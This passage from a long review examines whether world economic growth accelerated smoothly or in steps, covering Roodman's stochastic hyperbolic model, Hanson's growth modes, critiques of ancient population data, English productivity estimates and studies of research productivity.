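Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but by then income per person was rising fast, so later work concentrates on gross world product. Roodman credits DeLong with the first such series to cover a million years. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong used this relationship to estimate income per person at every earlier date from population growth. Roodman thinks this is unsafe, because the relationship comes from a period when the world was escaping its Malthusian limits and DeLong applied it to a period when those limits still held.

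Roodman's own series also starts with an assumption, that the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE each lived on $400 a year (in 1990 prices), Maddison's figure for subsistence. This gives a world product of $1.6 billion. From the year 1, he uses Maddison's income estimates for the dates that have them. Between those dates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. The Black Death therefore lowers world income per person in his series, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although he notes that European incomes probably rose after the plague.

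Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, output in this series grew 463-fold. Population grew 260-fold and income per person only 1.8-fold, so population accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth, measured in doublings. Even if the disputed ancient population counts are reliable, the early part of the output series is mostly the population series expressed in dollars, so it can't serve as a second, independent sign of acceleration. Output grew much faster than population only after 1820, when population rose sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold.

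### A growth model with random shocks

Kremer estimated B by comparing the growth rate over each interval with the population at its start, and treated whatever was left over as random error. Roodman found this inconsistent. A plague makes the population smaller, which slows its growth for a long time afterwards, so a shock doesn't cancel out at the next date. The problem is serious in a series whose first two dates are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

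To deal with it, he adapted a type of equation that economists use for the prices of shares and options:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

Y is world output and dt is a short time interval. The term with s is the growth equation used throughout, with B as the scale effect. The term with δ allows for a steady loss, as when people forget skills or tools wear out. The last term adds a random shock, dW, in every instant, and σ sets their typical size. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes all later growth. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

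He chose the power of Y in the last term because it keeps the equation solvable, and warns that it may misstate how random history was. His estimates suggest that it does, at least for recent decades. They imply that a typical yearly shock at the 2019 output level would raise or lower output by about 10%, but in his data, growth stayed between 2.9% and 4.3% in every year from 2011 to 2019.

### The estimates and how much they vary

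Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, for world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At that value, doubling the size of the economy would raise its growth rate by about 46%. Half of the simulations that start from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047. The data stop before the pandemic because the paper dates from 2020, although it appeared on a preprint server in May 2026.

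The table gives the preferred fit and the main variants, with standard errors in brackets.

| Series | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| World output from 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| World output from 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
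| World output from 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
| World output per person from 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |

B is well above zero in every row, so the finding that growth rose with size is fairly robust. The preferred date is not robust, because it moves by 26 years when yearly figures are used after 1950 instead of one per decade. Output tends to fall back after a boom and recover after a recession, so including the yearly figures could make the model underestimate the tendency to accelerate. But leaving them out is a judgement about the data, and the standard error of 8 years does not include the uncertainty from that choice.

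The starting date is also a judgement. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because he thinks language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. When he included the older figures along with the yearly ones, the model implied a 98% chance that the humans of a million years ago would never take off. They did so in only one of 99 simulated histories. Either humanity was very lucky or one set of constants can't describe life both before and after language.

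The result for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03. To compare the methods, Roodman applied both to simulated histories in which he knew the true B. Kremer's method gave estimates that varied nearly three times as widely as those from Roodman's, but on average they were too high by only 0.02. That bias is far too small to explain the gap, so the different periods the two studies cover probably also matter.

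The model fits output per person poorly, so its early date is worthless as a forecast. If the simulation starts in 10,000 BCE with the same constants, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. The model cannot produce incomes that stay flat for thousands of years and then rise.

Errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the projected date of the explosion if they all go in the same direction. Roodman reduced every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds and the newest by about 1%. This moved the explosion from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures instead moved it to 2043. These tests don't cover the case where some ancient figures are too high and others too low, which could create or hide a change in the growth rate.

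### Where the model fails

Simple exponential growth fits the series much worse, and a statistical test decisively rejects it. Few people would claim that output has grown at one constant rate for twelve thousand years, so this is not a demanding comparison. A sequence of separate growth modes, each with its own rate, is a more serious alternative, but the test does not address it.

Comparing actual growth with the rate expected under the fitted model is more revealing. The expected rates in the table come from putting Roodman's output figures and preferred constants into his equation, without the random shocks.

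| Period | Expected growth per year at start | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The model fits well between 1000 and 1820. It then predicts too little growth until about 1980 and too much afterward. For 2019, it predicts growth of 7.1% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%.

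This comparison uses constants estimated with the later data included. In a fairer test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and then simulated the next step. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four readings from 1990 to 2019 were all low. If the model were right, high and low readings would come in no particular order. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. In the fit to the full series, each reading after 1960 also falls lower in the predicted range than the one before.

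The predicted date of the explosion has moved later as new data have come in. When Roodman ended his data series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending the series to 2019 moved it to 2047. If the preferred model were right, world output in 2026 would be roughly two-thirds larger than in 2019. Growth at the pace of the 2010s would have made it about 28% larger, and output actually shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic.

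### What Roodman infers

Since output can't become infinite, Roodman interprets the predicted explosion as a sign that a system whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply. In one of his simulations, an economy begins with plenty of people but little technology, capital or skill. When the scarce inputs start at 0.03117 units each, the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. When they start at 0.03107, or 0.3% lower, it decays and never recovers. The example shows that long stagnation can come before either outcome, but it doesn't show that real history was so finely balanced, because Roodman picked the first value to make the timing resemble history.

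He considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of a move upwards. As possible causes of a move downwards, he mentions climate change, nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and the exhaustion of natural resources, which ended his other simulation in collapse. Both simulations assume that people keep investing the same shares of output whatever happens. People who saw a resource running out would probably use less of it, and people who became immensely rich might consume more and invest less, so he takes the results as a guide to direction, not size.

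Roodman describes his approach as an "outside view", which forecasts from the general record of growth and ignores what is particular about the present. The inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century, because population growth is slowing and countries that are now catching up with the richest will eventually have less catching up to do. He doesn't ask anyone to replace this view with his model, but he thinks it is too confident. Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, and he argues that economists have no theory of steady growth as simple as their explanation of acceleration. In the United States, for example, population growth has fallen from 2.9% to 0.7% a year since the 1820s, yet output per person has kept growing at much the same rate.

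The argument is a good reason not to assume that the growth pattern of the last two centuries is permanent, but it gives much less support to the forecast of an explosion around 2047. For that forecast to come true, growth would have to double from its pace in the 2010s to return to the curve, and then continue to accelerate. Growth has neither doubled nor accelerated in about half a century.

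## Whether growth rose smoothly or in steps

If growth usually runs at a steady rate and only rarely jumps to a faster one, half a century without acceleration would be unsurprising. On that reading, the smooth curves of von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman approximate growth that rose in steps. Each step is a growth mode, a long period with a roughly constant growth rate. The usual candidates are foraging, farming and industry.

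### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, knew of nobody who had fitted this idea to the numbers before him. He took DeLong's series for world output and replaced the oldest population figures with estimates from genetic research, which put about 10,000 people on Earth two million years ago. His simplest model adds several exponential curves together:

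Y = a₁·2^(t/T₁) + a₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Y is world output, t is time, and each term has its own starting size a and doubling time T. The slowest-growing term is the largest at first. A faster one may be too small to notice for thousands of years before it overtakes the slower terms. World growth speeds up even though each term grows at a constant rate.

With four terms, the average error was 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched nothing obvious in history. It seemed to be there only because industry took over from farming more gradually than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried three terms and a more flexible way of combining them. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

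Y = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

When c is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher c makes the switch more abrupt, and a c near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit had c = 2.4 for the switch from foraging to farming. Foraging and farming competed for the same land and labour. For the switch to industry, c was 0.09. Hanson thinks this makes sense because better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming in return. The fit's average error was 1.7%. The table shows this version, which he prefers. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, though it isn't economic growth.

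| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 144 |

The date for industry looks odd because a mode becomes dominant in the model only when it contributes more than the previous one. Growth in 2020 would still have been rising toward 11.6% a year, which doubles output in 6.3 years.

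On this reading, the tools of thought did little to accelerate growth. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* counts language, writing and the printing press among hundreds of innovations that were each part of a growth mode but did not raise the growth rate. Such tools might still have been necessary to keep a mode going. Hanson also tentatively suggests that the industrial mode came from a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who write to one another. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. His model predicts this kind of fast-growing activity inside a slow-growing economy before a change of mode.

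### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, which the economy as a whole has yet to reach. Dividing this by the three ratios in the table gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about a twentieth. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

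The narrow range is falsely precise because it comes from only two economic transitions and one biological one. Some changes in dating barely affect the forecast. If farming had taken over in 8000 BCE instead of 4856 BCE and produced the same total growth, its doubling time would be about 1,325 years, and the forecast would still be roughly two weeks. Changing the number of modes has a much larger effect. The four-term model splits the move to industry into two smaller steps, the first 15 times faster than farming and the second 4 times faster than the first. Output now doubles every 15 years in that model, and the next mode's doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

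The date of the next transition is less certain still. Hanson's preferred model gives 2067 if industry, once dominant, lasts for as many doublings as farming did, and 2075 if it lasts for as many as foraging did. When he used only the data up to 1900, the estimated date at which industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060, which would put the next transition at around 2109 or 2117. If he instead counted all the growth that industry had already caused, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996.

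Output grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. From the data up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth.

Recent growth supports the same conclusion. In the preferred model, two modes contribute equally in 2020, so the economy grows at the average of their rates, or about 5.5% a year. In Roodman's figures, growth was 3.6% a year in the 2010s. The comparison is slightly unfair, because DeLong multiplied modern output per person by four to allow for goods that didn't exist in 1800, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even allowing for this, growth fell short of the preferred model's rate and was closer to the 4.7% implied by the four-term sum. The four-term sum therefore has the better record, but its forecast is much vaguer.

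### How far the early figures can be trusted

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) first asked whether anyone knows enough about ancient growth rates to tell a smooth rise from a series of steps. He tested what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which holds that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy (a scale effect of B = 1).

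Garfinkel found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets and concludes that all of them rest on educated guesswork. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who reviewed Garfinkel's work, notes that compilers often filled gaps using their own ideas of how populations grow. A curve fitted to their figures may therefore reflect those ideas rather than actual population growth.

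Christiano also points out that much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. The table uses the population figures Roodman compiled, first unchanged and then with that estimate raised by 50%.

| Population in year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.037% | 0.064% |
| 252 million | 0.041% | 0.037% |

Growth sped up by about 70% with the original figure but slowed slightly with the higher one. Christiano thinks the real error could easily be larger than the difference between the two figures. Roodman's checks moved all the ancient figures together, so they couldn't reveal the effect of changing just one.

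Garfinkel also estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values that would produce an explosion. He adds that data this poor can't support a firm conclusion in either direction.

The same weakness undermines evidence for steps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt changes in estimates of gross world product. It found that output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although no earlier doubling had taken less than 4,000 years. Smooth growth with B = 1 would only have halved the doubling time, so a fourfold drop looks like a jump. But Garfinkel found almost no evidence behind the estimates for that period.

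Records are better for later centuries, but problems remain. The period from 1500 to 1800 fits Roodman's curve well, but Garfinkel thinks much of its population growth came from potatoes and maize, which Europeans brought back from the Americas. This one-time gain may hide any underlying trend. Population totals also remained uncertain. Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

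### Radiocarbon dates and regional jumps

Archaeology offers an independent measure of population growth. More people leave behind more charcoal, seeds and bones, so the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century roughly shows how a region's population changed. Garfinkel reports that such datasets, which rest on more evidence than the traditional estimates, are at least weakly in tension with the hyperbolic hypothesis. They often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers typically connect with the start of intensive farming in that region.

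The bursts came at different times in different places. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that when the people of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering. Foraging societies survived until quite recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia, and across all of Australia and the Arctic. If each region jumps once, but at a different time, the world total rises gradually, so smooth growth worldwide doesn't rule out steps in every region.

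Christiano argues, conversely, that world growth can step up without growth jumping in any region, because one fast-growing region can become a large part of the total. This could happen if a region with 1% of world output grew at 2% a year while the rest of the world grew at 0.1%.

| Years from start | Fast region's share of output | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 126 | 10% | 0.29% |
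| 242 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 357 | 90% | 1.8% |

World growth rises fifteenfold in about three and a half centuries, even though both parts of the world keep growing at a constant rate. The rise would look sudden in a series covering ten thousand years. The arithmetic is the same as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, but Christiano thinks the fast region got ahead through ordinary variation in a continuous process, not by discovering a separate growth mode.

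He also doubts the radiocarbon evidence itself. The relationship between the number of people and the remains they leave may change when their way of life does, as when they settle down to farm. It is also unclear whether "intensive farming" refers to a definite event or just to the moment when a region's numbers began to rise. When he tried fitting curves to simulated histories from models of smooth but random growth, individual histories often looked like two separate exponentials. Garfinkel accepts some of these objections and gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the readings.

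### Simplicity and goodness of fit

Because the data are so weak, the choice depends partly on which reading was more likely before looking at them. Christiano favours the smooth curve because it is simpler. A model with more adjustable constants will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so it should start with a lower probability. Hanson's models have eight constants, compared with three for a hyperbolic curve. Christiano also argues that people take growth in steps seriously only because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions, and that this impression comes from much the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

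He adds that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are best, and that three exponentials fit this period badly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* partly supports the smooth reading of this period. In DeLong's series, the scale effect is between 0.5 and 0.75, and an observer who extrapolated on this basis at any time from 1300 to 1950 would have expected the explosion in the later twentieth century. That the forecast barely changed for six centuries suggests a real regularity, although growth then fell well short of it.

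Garfinkel replies that nobody should expect a messy transition, spreading from country to country, to look like a sum of exponentials. He lists many differences between industrial and earlier economies, including energy sources, transport speed, schooling, financial institutions and organised research. Christiano objects that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, because changes with separate causes would come at separate times. Garfinkel thinks the changes came within a few centuries of each other and that some caused others, though he finds existing explanations unsatisfying. He considers the two readings about equally plausible. Among the alternatives to the smooth curve, he finds it most likely that growth within each era followed no neat pattern but couldn't exceed a rough upper limit.

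Roodman replies that Garfinkel tested whether B equals 1, and that rejecting this value would refute Kremer's estimate but not rule out a singularity, which requires only that B be above 0. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, well below 1.

He also objects to comparing curves without saying how the historical data should scatter around them. Any curve fits if every deviation from it counts as noise. For instance, a curve that levelled off in 1950 would "fit" later population growth with a long run of errors in the same direction. If the errors are supposed to be independent, such a run is evidence against the curve.

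In Hanson's comparison, an error of 1.8% rather than 10% is a bigger improvement than five extra constants would normally produce, if the errors are independent. But Hanson reports that his main errors come in waves lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so his 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent ones would. Roodman's model does specify its errors, and by that standard its misses in the nineteenth century and since 1990 count against it. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

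### English productivity since 1250

England has wage and population records good enough to study one country's transition closely. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of land, labour and capital don't account for. Their simplest model is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α determines how much wages fall when more people work the same land. The Black Death makes α measurable because plague killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. The changes between the 1340s and the 1360s give an α of 0.70, so a 1% smaller population meant about 0.7% higher wages.

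With α known, any change in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so technology can hardly have improved in between. After that, population and wages rose together.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade, simple model | Full model |
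|---|---|---|
| 1250 to about 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| About 1600 to 1810 | 4% | 2% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 19% | 5% |

The full model includes capital and allows for land becoming less important as coal replaced firewood and draught animals. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and 92% in 1850. The simple model counts this declining dependence on land as higher productivity, so it shows a much larger jump after 1810.

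These results count against a single leap around 1800, since growth had begun about two centuries earlier. They fit Garfinkel's description of a transition spread over several centuries. The causes that Bouscasse and colleagues consider plausible include printing and the literacy that followed, the Reformation, overseas trade and the decline of feudalism. The dating is approximate, with a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

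The study can't show that growth changed in steps, because its model assumes steps. The model allows exactly two changes in the average growth rate. It fixes one at 1810 and estimates the date of the other within the range 1550 to 1800. In the simple model, growth rises gently within the middle period, from 3.2% per decade before 1640 to 4.5% after 1680. The study also can't rule out slow growth in the Middle Ages, because its estimate for the period before 1600 ranges from −1% to 2% per decade. Kremer's population figures imply about 0.4%.

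Other historians have reached very different results from English records. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. England's economy is one of the best documented, so estimates for the whole world deserve even less confidence.

The study also shows a problem with using population to track technology. Kremer's model assumes that population adjusts fully to the level technology can support. In England, a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and a plague's effect on population took more than a century to fall by half. A sudden improvement in technology would therefore have taken centuries to have its full effect on population, so population could have risen smoothly even if technology advanced in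 steps.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Growth without a new breakthrough | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | rises as the economy grows | should already be under way |
| Series of modes | settles at the current mode's rate | a rare jump, at a date that is hard to estimate |
| One jump with industry | stays steady or declines | the historical record gives no particular reason to expect it |

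Recent decades fit the smooth curve worst. But in Hanson's stepwise model, as in the smooth curve, growth speeds up as output rises. In his preferred version, output grew about 480-fold between the start of foraging and the start of farming, and its growth rate rose 246-fold. Over the farming era, output grew about 190-fold and its growth rate rose 144-fold. Both correspond to a scale effect of about 0.9 in the growth equation, which means the growth rate rises even more steeply with output than in Roodman's curve, but with long pauses between increases.

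Roodman notes that a continuing series of such revolutions would also lead to a singularity. If a mode that doubles output every two weeks lasted for eight doublings, it would end after 16 weeks. A successor 150 times faster would complete its eight doublings in about 18 hours, and the next in about 7 minutes. Even an endless series of these intervals would add up to a finite time, as on a hyperbolic curve. Hanson expects physical limits to end the series, but he thinks one more jump is a reasonable possibility.

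Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* therefore argues that explosive growth this century would remain plausible even if better data refuted the smooth curve. It concedes that the case would be somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel agrees more with the second point than the first, and concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than many people suppose. Christiano thinks the long record supports little more than "maybe, maybe not", but considers even that important because most people assume the future will resemble the recent past.

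If growth comes in modes, aggregate output will give little warning of the next one. The earliest sign would be a small part of the economy that grows far faster than the rest and doesn't slow down as it gets bigger. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points a year to total growth, and about 10 a year or two later.

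## Patents, papers and the productivity of research

If inventors started working faster, patents and scientific papers might show it before world output did. Usable records of both go back to about 1800 or earlier, so researchers don't have to infer technology from population for this period. But the records measure different things.

Writers can report that innovation is accelerating, steady or in decline, depending on which figure they choose. Suppose 100 engineers make ten innovations a year, which together raise a machine's speed by 20%. A generation later, 1,000 engineers make 50 innovations a year, and the machine's speed still rises by 20% a year. The number of innovations a year has grown fivefold, the proportional improvement hasn't changed, and the improvement per engineer has fallen by 90%.

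### The number of papers

*Growth rates of modern science* (2020), by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, combines four databases to track the number of scientific publications since the beginnings of modern science. The total grew by an average of 4.1% a year, doubling about every 17 years. Four or five periods with different growth rates fit the data better than a single rate, and the researchers link the changes to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

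They analysed the running total of publications, not the number in each year. If scientists had published 1,000 papers and then added exactly 100 a year, the total would grow by 10% in the first year and 9.1% in the second. Yearly output therefore has to keep rising for the total to grow at a steady rate, although one bad year would hardly be visible. The papers don't have to be equally important, and researchers who split one result into two papers double the count without discovering anything more.

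### Innovations per head

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, estimated that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by world population, and fitted a modified bell curve to the results. He also estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

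The table shows what his fitted curve implies for the number of events as well as the number per head.

| Year | World population | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 billion | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 13 | 33 |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 6 | 36 |

The number of events rose by about 70% between 1873 and 2000, while the number per head fell by more than 60%. Huebner acknowledged that much of the added population lived in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, discusses the falling share of the world's population that produces innovations. A fall in that share lowers innovation per head even if innovators are as productive as before.

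To reduce this problem, Huebner also divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, it had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999, which is hard to reconcile with a steady approach to a limit. Patent numbers also depend on the law and on how often firms choose to file.

Reason calls the list of events subjective, and its entries are certainly uneven, with 37 involving space shuttle missions. Huebner replies that removing minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. That may be true, but a book has limited space, so its compilers could hardly have listed events in proportion to the growth of science.

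Huebner's choice of curve is a bigger problem. A bell curve eventually falls, so fitting one produces a limit whether or not one exists. The only alternative Huebner considered was that innovation per head rises exponentially. But even without a limit, innovation per head could stay flat or fall if discoveries became harder while the number of inventors grew.

### Breakthrough patents

Most patents have little effect on later technology, so counting them all is a poor way to measure major advances. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the texts of US patents to find the important ones. As Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* explains, a patent scores highly if its text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. This suggests that the inventor did something new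 and that others built on it.

The method can be applied to patents from 1840 onwards. It finds waves of breakthroughs in electricity and transport in the 1880s, in chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and in computers and communication after 1980. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic* lists the telephone, the internal combustion engine and the incandescent light bulb among the breakthroughs of the late nineteenth century. According to Poets&Quants (2019), the researchers consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones.

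This counts against the long decline Huebner described, but it doesn't show acceleration either. Three comparable waves in about 140 years suggest that breakthroughs come in bursts with no strong trend, although far more people were doing research in the last wave than in the first. The method may also make a field that invents new vocabulary look more original than it is, and there are few later patents to compare with the most recent ones.

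### Whether science has become less disruptive

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses citations to assess whether new work replaces what came before. A study counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the works it built on, and as consolidating if they cite both.

Papers and patents have become less disruptive on average, as measured by an index that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when later works cite a study without citing its references. If ten later papers cite a study or its references, and six cite only the study, two cite both and two cite only the references, the study's index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Across 45 million papers, the average index fell by between 92% and 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Across 3.9 million patents, it fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010. The number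 of highly disruptive works hardly changed, but the number of less disruptive works grew enormously as the average fell.

Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data caused the decline. A paper with no references in the database gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as another paper cites it, because the score falls below 1 only if later papers cite its references. Most of these papers did have references that the database had failed to record. Such gaps became rarer over time, which lowered the average score. Even random citations produced a similar decline in their reanalysis.

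Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remained statistically significant after they removed these records. But reference lists have also grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the study it cites. This lowers the study's score even if the research is just as original. Because the decline's size and cause are both disputed, it is weak evidence that science has slowed.

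### Improvement per unit of research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured proportional improvement and compared it with the effort behind it. They defined research productivity by the equation

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The OECD describes the number of effective researchers as spending on research and development divided by the wage of a scientist, which gives the number of scientists the money could have employed. A firm that spends $300 million when scientists earn $150,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 1,200 people and spends the rest on equipment.

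The best-known result is that doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took more than 18 times as many effective researchers by the end of the study as in the early 1970s. If research productivity had stayed the same, 18 times the effort would have doubled density about every six weeks. The table shows Chicago Booth's summary of other results.

| Field | Rise in research effort needed to keep up progress |
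|---|---|
| Computer chips | more than 18-fold |
| Corn and soybeans | almost 24-fold |
| Cotton and wheat | 6- to 10-fold |
| Health | almost 16-fold |
| 15,000 US firms | 15-fold over 30 years |

Unlike in the other cases, the number of researchers at firms grew too slowly to offset the fall in research productivity. It grew by 2–5% a year, while productivity fell by 9% a year. Over 30 years, the number of researchers rose about two- to fourfold, but keeping growth steady required a fifteenfold rise, so the growth that came from firms' research must have slowed. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

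Results for single products show that research effort also rose steeply within single fields. This rules out one harmless explanation of the national figures, that researchers spread out over more kinds of product, in which case each product could have received the same effort and improved at the same rate as before. Nintil notes that Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and found falling research productivity among firms in China and Germany.

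The figures already include much of the benefit of better research tools. Buying more computers counts as additional research effort, but if the same money buys a much faster computer, any resulting discoveries raise research productivity. Research productivity fell anyway, so better tools did not make up for the growing difficulty of further improvement and anything else that made research less effective.

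The decline in research productivity depends partly on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling of chip density as equal, which is the right measure here because whether progress compounds depends on proportional improvement. Measured by transistors added, research productivity rose sharply. Twenty doublings make a chip about a million times denser, and the last adds roughly half a million times as many transistors as the first.

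Measured research effort may also have grown faster than actual effort. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon point out in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity and that data from before the Second World War are usually missing. If inventors moved from their own workshops into company laboratories, measured research would rise even if the number of inventors did not.

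*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) links US firms to their patents over 46 years to separate finding ideas from turning them into growth. Patents per researcher rose, and the relationship between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable. The part of growth unrelated to patenting declined. This weakens the case that discoveries have become rarer, since firms may have grown more slowly for other reasons, such as less competition. But patents vary in how much improvement they represent, and firms may have divided their ideas among more of them, so the study doesn't show that each researcher produces as much proportional improvement as before.

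### Productivity growth by constant amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity grows by constant amounts, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. In Jones and colleagues' simple description of the United States after the Second World War, productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by about 0.025 every year. Growth was therefore 2.5% at first, 1.25% by 1987, when productivity had doubled, and about 1% by 2007. On this view, the fall in the growth rate should have been expected.

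The researchers compared the two models by using each to forecast US productivity ten years ahead, starting in 1890. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight. Neither model predicted a jump in growth in the 1930s, and data up to 1960 didn't show which was more accurate. After that, the exponential model's forecasts were repeatedly too high, and by the end of the series almost all the weight had moved to the additive model. The additive model's typical ten-year error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1.

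The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. The paper's text lists Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors shows Greece. In the median country, the additive model's error was 44% smaller. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose roughly in a straight line, even during their "miracle" decades, but the evidence for China is ambiguous. The researchers claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation and accept that they can't reject a slight upward curve.

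In the growth equation, adding a constant amount each year corresponds to a scale effect of B = −1. Existing technology then doesn't make the next gain any larger. Jones and colleagues similarly say that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge but don't multiply it.

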